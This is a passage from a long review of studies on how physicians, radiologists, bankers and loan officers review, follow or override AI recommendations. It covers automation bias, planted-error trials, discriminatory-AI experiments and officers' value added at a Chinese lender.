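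Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists relied too little on AI. In an experiment first published in 2023, they had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 cases. The radiologists sometimes had only the X-ray and sometimes also had the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions or both. Agarwal and colleagues report that the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them had something to gain from it. On average, however, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, while the clinical history did.

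Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with what they saw themselves. One is giving the prediction too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by the square root of eight instead and gets a 41% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, she will reject a recommendation that she should have accepted.

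The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading. If both are based on the same faint shadow, the prediction adds less evidence than it seems to. Perhaps it should only double her odds, in which case multiplying them by eight would count the shadow twice. If she makes both mistakes, her estimate can be too high or too low. In the experiment, AI predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

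Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, if radiologists can't correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This raises doubts about final confirmation, which always combines the two.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), by a second team, re-analyses the radiologists' data, adds a new experiment, and finds automation neglect in both. People gave weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate, and they gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

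That last result might help explain why Dratsch's radiologists, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, followed the software so readily. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the type of image and the form of the advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities, which may be easier to partly discount.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

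An LLM gives a diagnosis with a fluent argument for it, whereas an image model usually gives a label or a probability. A physician using an LLM therefore has to judge the argument as well as the conclusion. Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians do this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

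The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could consult conventional sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

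Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

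These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted 14-point gap in leading diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the flawed cases, and physicians offered the flawed advice got about 62% of those cases right. That is a higher catch rate than any group achieved in Dratsch's experiment, but it includes physicians who never looked at ChatGPT's advice and so couldn't be misled by it. The rate was probably lower among those who did look.

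Physicians in the trial were still influenced by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The same researchers have since tested warning signals with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Is it the AI or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's trial shows the effect of misinformation in general. If they are right, physicians might have done just as badly after reading a wrong textbook page or hearing a wrong opinion from a colleague, and we would learn nothing specific about AI from the result.

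The trial can't answer this objection because both of its groups had access to ChatGPT, as its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, confirms. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the 14-point difference came from the harm done by wrong advice and how much from the loss of correct advice. It still wouldn't have settled the objection, because that would require giving some physicians the same errors attributed to someone else, such as a colleague.

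A 2024 trial with a no-AI group offers some guidance on how much damage the wrong advice did. Fifty physicians diagnosed up to six vignettes and were graded on a similar mix of diagnoses, evidence and next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with an LLM scored a median of 76%, while those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If access to correct advice also added only about two points in Qazi's trial, then wrong advice caused nearly all of the 14-point difference.

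One reason to doubt this is that Qazi's physicians had been trained in AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that some research suggests physicians get more out of LLMs when they have had such training. Correct advice may therefore have helped Qazi's physicians more, and the loss of that help may account for more of the difference. In the 2024 trial, the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so a trained physician could gain a lot from using it.

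The comparison between AI and human advice comes from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with chest X-rays. The researchers gave eight cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

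Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but labelling it as AI advice made no significant difference to accuracy among either the radiologists or the other physicians. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Some of these errors would probably have happened anyway, but it is unknown how many because nobody read the X-rays without advice.

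At least for X-rays, Gaube's results support the main point of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, that wrong advice misleads physicians whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. This is still a problem for a hospital that uses final confirmation, because a physician can show automation bias even if a colleague's advice would have been equally misleading.

AI advice may differ from a colleague's advice in how often and when physicians receive it. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas an AI system can show its answer first and prompt them to look for evidence that confirms it. A single mistake in the software can also recur in every similar case.

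### When patient outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers who see how their decisions turn out could, in principle, learn that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had wrongly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, when the drug had the same effect on everyone. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

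In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but to only 56% of the others, so many patients went without a drug that would have helped them. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but physicians gave it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

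In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look accurate to a physician who compared only the two groups' recovery rates. Physicians treated patients labelled highly sensitive more often, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others.

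The physician could discover the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups, or treated patients with untreated ones. The average physician left only about three highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to learn much from. Banks have a more extreme version of this problem with the loan applicants they refuse.

This explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. The physicians credited a useless drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Vinas and colleagues call this error an illusion of causality, which people are known to make without AI too. Their earlier study found the same pattern among members of the public.

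Neither experiment had a group without labels, so we can't say how much better the physicians would have learned without them. The physicians were recruited through an online platform and said that they were doctors. They knew nothing about a patient beyond the AI's label, so it was reasonable to trust it at first. It is worrying, though, that seeing 60 patients did not change their minds. Vinas and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI and opinions of this AI's reliability only in the first experiment, and neither had a significant effect on how often the physicians gave the drug.

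### Changing one's mind for good advice

Physicians who are willing to change their decisions can benefit from good AI advice, but wrong advice can also mislead them. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether physicians would change their answers in response to an LLM. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions about the case. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or asked it questions, and could then revise their choice.

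Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among the half of physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman. Much of the improvement came from a question that only 12% answered correctly at first. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but most physicians had chosen a stress test within two or three days.

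The experiment randomised which patient the physicians saw, but not whether they received AI advice. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from having a second chance to answer. GPT-4 also had an advantage on this case, because the written summary it was given stated an abnormality in the heart tracing that the physicians had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues think this advantage is unlikely to explain the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

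The physicians' willingness to change their answers can help or harm, depending on the AI's advice. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, its answers varied, and it sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice could have led physicians who had correctly chosen the emergency department to change to a worse answer. The experiment can't show how many would have done so, because the advice it tested was mostly right.

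*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* has the same gap, because it showed emergency physicians only correct AI output. When they had initially missed a subtle collapsed lung, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan about two-thirds of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't assess automation bias from this result. If the same physicians responded just as readily to false alarms, a less accurate AI could lead to many unnecessary scans.

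### From planted errors to practice

When physicians are randomly assigned to receive wrong advice, as in Qazi's trial, a difference between the groups' diagnoses is good evidence that the advice caused it. Across experiments with different tasks, wrong advice misled some physicians in every group, and experience tended to reduce its influence without removing it.

The size of the effect is much less transferable. A quarter of the advice was wrong in Gaube's experiment, 30% in Dratsch's after the opening run of correct suggestions, and half in Qazi's flawed-advice group. If the other cases in Qazi's trial were unaffected, the adjusted difference implies a loss of about 28 points per flawed case. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. A benefit of two points in each of the other cases, as in the 2024 trial, would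 outweigh that. The loss and benefit figures come from different trials, so this is only an illustration.

Wrong recommendations may also do more damage on average in practice than in an experiment, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A physician who notices two bad recommendations in an hour also has more reason to check the third than a physician who hasn't seen one for a month.

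Vignettes probably have the opposite effect. A physician reading a written case can't examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day to see what develops, and any of these might expose a wrong diagnosis. Some participants may also try less hard than they would at work, because no real patient suffers if they are wrong. The relative strength of these influences will vary between tasks. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram works mainly from the images, much as in an experiment, while a physician on a ward can keep checking a diagnosis for days.

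The catch rate can also depend heavily on the kind of error, as it did in Beck's experiment with emissions figures. Tschandl and colleagues picked wrong diagnoses at random, some of which may have been easy to dismiss. Qazi and colleagues wrote clinically significant errors, and the pathologists faced a real model's mistakes. An experiment can therefore predict a hospital's catch rate only if its errors resemble those the hospital's own system makes.

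*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no sign that physicians were copying an AI chatbot wholesale. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling apart physicians' clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the comparison doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, including how often they caught its errors.

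*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) uses records from a deployed AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists disagreed with the AI much less often as they gained experience, and then the rate of disagreement levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was reliable or stopped checking it so carefully, and the records alone don't show which. Planting a few known errors among the routine scans, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, would help distinguish these explanations.

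## Lenders, analysts and advisers who decide after an AI

A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, while a doctor can often check a diagnosis within days. Even a default does not prove that the recommendation to lend was wrong, because a lender that accepts a 10% risk expects one such loan in ten to fail. Researchers who study final confirmation in finance therefore rarely know which recommendations were wrong, as they would in an experiment with planted errors. They work instead with repayments, profits and games played for money. The people they study also have something at stake, since a loan officer's pay may depend on how many loans they approve.

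### Following a discriminatory AI, but only weakly

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 705 banking and 706 human resources professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023.

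The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire and earned more if that person had solved more sums, while the bankers chose whom to lend to and earned more if that person had repaid more.

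About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

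Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as much as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than participants without AI.

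The discriminatory AI nevertheless changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose people choosing between equally qualified men and women pick the woman 52% of the time. If an AI that always favours men switches one in 20 of all choices from the woman to the man, women's share falls to 47%. A participant making 12 choices would change fewer than one on average, and might reasonably feel that the AI had made no difference.

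Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fits the little weight they gave the AI's grades. But people can underuse an AI's information about who will repay and still be swayed by its bias in favor of men.

The researchers also report that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when its bias matched their own preferences. This is weak evidence that people trusted the AI selectively, because someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that favours men even without looking at its grades. Personal preferences affected choices about equally whether participants had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI, which suggests that the AI shifted people's choices by similar amounts whatever their initial preferences.

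We can't calculate a catch rate from this experiment, because a recommendation could be both discriminatory and profitable. Including gender and nationality raised the measured accuracy of the lending model from 84.5% to 91.7%, and that of the hiring model from 84.5% to 91.3%. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not use a separate test set. A participant paid by results therefore had a reason to accept discriminatory recommendations. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

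Bankers predicted whether a stranger would repay a loan, while recruiters predicted how fast someone could add. Most participants in both groups would have benefited from following the AI. However, Gaudeul and colleagues pool the two groups when they analyse how the AI affected choices, so bankers may have followed it more or less closely than the 55% average suggests.

### A banker's final say and a banker's name

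Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied what happens to AI advice when a banker has the final say, and how customers respond to it. They worked with a large German savings bank in 2021, using advice about investing in personal loans from an online platform. The researchers used old loans and knew which had defaulted, so they could check the advice against the actual outcomes. Their AI was trained on about a million past loans and predicted defaults with 73% accuracy.

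Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk, and could earn money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points in accuracy to a gain of about two. It shows no clear harm from giving bankers the final say, but doesn't rule out moderate harm.

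Accuracy was similar because the bankers corrected the AI nearly as often as they wrongly overrode it. The only options were to invest or not to invest, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. They disagreed in 30% of cases, and the net loss in accuracy was three points, so the bankers must have corrected the AI in about 13.5% of cases and wrongly overridden it in about 16.5%. If the AI was right on 70% of these loans, as it was on the ten that the researchers later showed to customers, the bankers had a catch rate of about 45% and a false-override rate of about 24%. Both are close to the rates estimated earlier from Berger and colleagues' datasets.

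In the second part of the study, 130 customers each received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it. They decided once without advice and again with it. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive advice from the AI or from a banker working with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but believed it came from a banker alone.

Customers followed the advice more often when a banker was involved. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, final decisions matched it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without one. Across all ten loans, the adjusted difference was 15.5 percentage points. It was about 21 points for loans the adviser rated as riskier and about 9 points for the others, though the 9-point difference was not statistically significant.

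Customers followed the advice just as much when they believed that a banker had worked without AI, which suggests that they were not simply expecting a banker and an AI to give better advice together than either would alone. Yang and colleagues examined the reasons further in an online experiment with 87 participants, who all received identical advice and learned that it was correct about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it more when a banker was involved, by about seven percentage points after adjustment. They did not seem to think bankers were especially accurate, since before seeing any advice they had estimated bankers' accuracy at significantly below 70%.

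Emotional trust, meaning comfort in relying on the adviser, seemed to be what mattered. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement was associated with more emotional trust, and participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more. However, the researchers asked about trust only after participants had made their final decisions, so following the advice may have increased trust instead of the other way round.

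The extra trust benefited the bank's customers because the advice was mostly good. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher when customers knew that a banker had worked with the AI. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives large losses a lot of weight, so customers did not necessarily earn 45% more euros on average.

With worse advice, the same trust would have cost customers money. If 79% of customers also followed wrong advice under a banker's name and 68% followed it under the AI's, the banker would have to remove about 14% of the errors just to keep the number of customers acting on wrong advice the same. Customers can't tell whether the banker checked the advice, so a bank could probably gain much of this trust by putting a banker's name on advice that the banker had approved without reading.

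### Reasons that help reviewers choose what to override

The bankers in that experiment overrode about as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. To improve on the AI, they would have had to choose their overrides better. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on microloans by Wang, Zhang and Lu, tested whether seeing the algorithm's reasons helps people do this. Only some of the loan evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation.

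Tian Lu describes the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but their overrides were more often right. They were especially likely to disagree when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, an evaluator might doubt a recommendation to refuse a loan if the main factors included a steady income and a clean repayment record. Evaluators who saw the reasons refused fewer creditworthy applicants, without approving significantly more loans that ended in default.

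In signal detection terms, the reasons improved the evaluators' discrimination and left their threshold for overriding roughly unchanged. Lu says that the gains came from a small number of cases because the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The break-even condition predicts this for an AI that makes few errors.

These results are more encouraging than those of Khanna and colleagues, who found in an experiment that explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. The results may differ because reviewers can notice a contradiction, but have no such clue when a wrong answer comes with a coherent argument. If so, showing reasons will help with errors that leave a visible inconsistency and do little about the rest. Lu does not give effect sizes in the interview, so we don't know how large the improvement was.

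An earlier trial by Lu and Zhang (2024) examined both explanations and the amount of information evaluators received. According to Yang and colleagues, it suggests that people can improve on an AI when their information is well calibrated and the AI's explanations are clear, so giving a reviewer more information does not always help.

### What loan officers added at a Chinese lender

A loan officer may also know things that the AI does not. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, tried to measure the value of this knowledge at a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the company's decisions until 2020, after which an AI decided every application alone. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates, which limited how much more it could charge for risky loans, and competition was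 pushing it towards borrowers whom data alone did not describe well.

The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

These officers often overrode the AI. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also lent more than the AI recommended (an average of about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17).

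To find out whether these changes made money, the researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The actual profit is the present value of everything the borrower paid, including any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. To estimate the profit on the AI's terms, they scaled the loan and its repayments by the ratio of the AI's recommended amount to the officer's, and used the AI's interest rate. When the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They then calculated

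officer's contribution = (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed

In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. On the AI's terms, the borrower would have taken an estimated 50,000 yuan, and the company would have made an estimated 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference in profit, 2,442 yuan, divided by 100,000, or 2.4%.

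The officer in this example made more money by lending twice as much, but each yuan lent on the AI's terms would have earned more (7.0% instead of 5.9%). The pattern appears similar across the whole sample. The officers' average profit was about 9% higher than the estimate for the AI (13,153 yuan against 12,109), but they approved 27% more credit. Whether the extra lending was worthwhile depends on what the company pays for the money it lends. Chen and colleagues calculate present values using the interbank lending rate. If the company pays more than that, the officers contributed less than estimated.

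The method also leaves out any benefit from the AI recognising a bad borrower. If the AI recommended refusing someone who later defaulted, the estimate assumes that lending the money elsewhere would have led to the same default. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar results using only the 15,513 loans that did not default, but this excludes the cases in which the AI's refusal might have been most valuable. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal in the end, partly because the company pursues debts hard and sometimes contacts a borrower's relatives and business associates.

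The officers' average contribution was positive but small, at 0.2% of the amount borrowed. They lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of loans.

### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

The researchers then looked at which kinds of loans the officers handled better or worse. The table shows how much higher or lower the officer's contribution was on loans with each feature than on loans without it, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

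| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
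| Officer and borrower share a home province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
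| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows concern soft information, or knowledge that is hard to express as data. For instance, one officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The officers contributed more when their comments contained such information, perhaps because it helped them judge who would repay. But officers have to justify their decisions in writing, so those who wanted to lend far more than the AI recommended may have written more. Since larger loans tend to raise the measured contribution, officers who wrote long comments could have high measured contributions even if the information in their comments was useless.

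Chen and colleagues attribute the next three results to conflicts between the officers' interests and the company's. Officers may be lenient with people from their home province. They seldom visit the staff who handle applications in remote areas, so they may miss misleading applications from there. A large screen in the meeting room shows how many loans each officer has approved, which puts pressure on those who have fallen behind. The random assignment of applications strengthens the finding about home provinces, because officers could not pick their borrowers. But the effect of a shared home province disappeared in another test that used the logarithm of profit.

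Fatigue may explain why officers contributed slightly less at the busiest hours and around holidays. The researchers cite Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019), who showed that financial analysts' forecasts become less accurate as their workload builds up over the day. But the officers may just have been more rushed at those times.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is less convincing. One officer did tell the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But the researchers inferred aversion rather than measuring officers' attitudes loan by loan. They relied on whether the borrower had loans elsewhere, on the grounds that an AI handles complex cases better, and on whether the officer requested documents that the AI had already processed. A borrower's other loans don't show what the officer thought of the AI. Requesting the documents could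 be a sign of distrust, but a careful reviewer would also make this kind of check, which the students and pilots in the early aviation experiments too often failed to do.

Together with controls for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer, all these features explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contribution from loan to loan.

### A change in incentives

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers and did not explicitly consider the quality of their loans. From 1 July, it evaluated officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each.

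The last two columns of the table show how the results changed in the second half of the year. Comments about family support were associated with a larger contribution than before, and the losses associated with home provinces and remote areas shrank. But the officers did worse when they were behind their colleagues, when the borrower had other loans and when they approved loans at peak hours. All six changes were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding quality made officers use soft information better and reduced some conflicts of interest, but worsened algorithm aversion and fatigue.

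The apparent increase in aversion may simply be caution. An officer newly accountable for defaults has good reason to lend less to someone who already owes money to other lenders. The researchers' measure tends to rise with the amount lent, so this caution can look like a loss of value.

We also can't be sure that the new policy caused the changes, because it applied to all the officers at once. Around the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that brings in applications. The researchers excluded loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more of the longer-lasting loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

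### What approved loans cannot show

The company says that privacy rules prevent it from keeping information about rejected applications, so its records contain only approved loans. They show that the AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but not what share of the AI's refusals the officers overturned. Suppose the officers approved 1,000 loans, including 610 that the AI had recommended refusing. The records would be the same whether the officers confirmed another 610 refusals, and so overturned half of the AI's refusals, or confirmed 5,490 and overturned only a tenth.

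Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications do not affect their results, because the AI and the officer both refused them. This is reasonable for measuring how much profit officers added, since an officer who agrees with the AI changes nothing. But some of those applicants would have repaid, and nobody can count how many.

The data also exclude applications that the AI recommended approving but the officer refused. The company told the researchers that such cases are rare, but we can't confirm this from approved loans alone. In each case, the officer either caught an error or refused a good loan. Without these cases, and without knowing what happened to the other refused applicants, we can't calculate the officers' catch rate or false-override rate.

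Researchers who randomly vary how much freedom lenders have don't need to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) did this with trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later. All the lenders in their field experiment saw recommendations from an automated system, and half also got a slider to adjust its score. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders with this extra discretion reduced their credit risk more on average, especially with private companies that had no social media accounts. An automated system probably has little information about such companies, so the result fits the idea that people contribute most where data are scarce.

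The lenders without the slider also made their own decisions, so the trial shows the value of additional discretion rather than of having a person involved at all. Chen and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to ordinary loans, because trade credit is short-term and carries no explicit interest rate.

### Traffic lights and special cases in Germany

Information missing from the data is also a recurring theme in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of consumer lending in Germany. The researchers interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study describes systems that recommend a decision with a traffic light. Green means the bank's adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system can't reach a clear answer, and the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst,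 who decides largely independently. The recommendation depends heavily on an outside credit score, usually from Schufa, the agency whose scores were at issue in a ruling by the EU's highest court.

These systems follow rules that the bank's management has set and do not use machine learning. Some employees who work closely with them still call them AI, and Züger and colleagues found that even experts sometimes greatly overestimate what the systems can do. An adviser who overestimates a system may assume that it accounts for circumstances that its rules don't cover.

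The yellow light directs staff to cases the system flags as uncertain, but not to those it gets wrong with high confidence. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension began, but the system registered only that he had no income and would have recommended refusal. Another interviewee recalled an employee who processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave, whose situation did not fit the usual rules. In cases like these, a person can catch the error because the applicant has explained something the form has no field for. Coarse signals such as a traffic light may also affect how closely staff look at a case, an effect researchers have tested for with loan specialists.

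Human judgement can also work against applicants. An adviser described colleagues who refused a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the lender would reject a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good. Such a refusal is a false override if the system would have approved the loan and the customer would have repaid it, but the bank never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid.

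Züger and colleagues write that incentives and attitudes to error influence whether staff depart from a recommendation. An employee whose bonus depends on the total amount lent may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may hesitate to override the system, because a failed loan is easier to blame on the system if they followed its recommendation.

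The interviews show what experts believe about their work but don't measure how often they correct errors. One risk manager insisted that people make the final decision, whatever the rating. That may well be true, but a sincere account can be wrong, as when the pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered cues that had never appeared.

### Auditors and stock analysts

Research on auditors has looked mainly at whether they use AI too little. Commerford and colleagues studied auditors' reliance on AI for complex estimates (2022) and how letting auditors provide input affects that reliance (2024). Chen and colleagues cite both studies in describing algorithm aversion. Such aversion can lead an auditor to wrongly dismiss an AI's warning about a company's estimate, which leaves the company's error in its accounts. In lending, a loan officer who wrongly dismisses an AI's recommendation introduces a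 new error.

Cao and colleagues (2024) built an AI stock analyst and compared its performance with that of human analysts. They then reversed the usual order by giving the AI the human analysts' forecasts as an additional input. Chen and colleagues report that the human forecasts were most valuable for companies with illiquid shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a high risk of financial distress. Such companies' past accounts are probably a poor guide to their future.

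In this arrangement people contribute what they know, but the AI makes the final forecast. A model can learn from past results how much weight to give a human forecast, whereas the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues found it hard to judge how much weight to give an AI's predictions. The drawback is that nobody reviews the final forecast to stop one that is obviously wrong.

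## What happened when AI entered clinical practice

Researchers have followed clinicians using AI in breast screening, colonoscopy and primary care. Unlike the experiments with planted errors, these studies involve real patients and AI output that is mostly right. Most of them measure how well clinicians and AI perform together, and few record enough to show how often clinicians caught the AI's mistakes.

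### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older form of AI, marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to act on the marks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

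The results of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined records from 1998 to 2002 at community facilities in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A 2011 study found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women for tests without finding a larger share of cancers. The invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD and found no improvement in detection.

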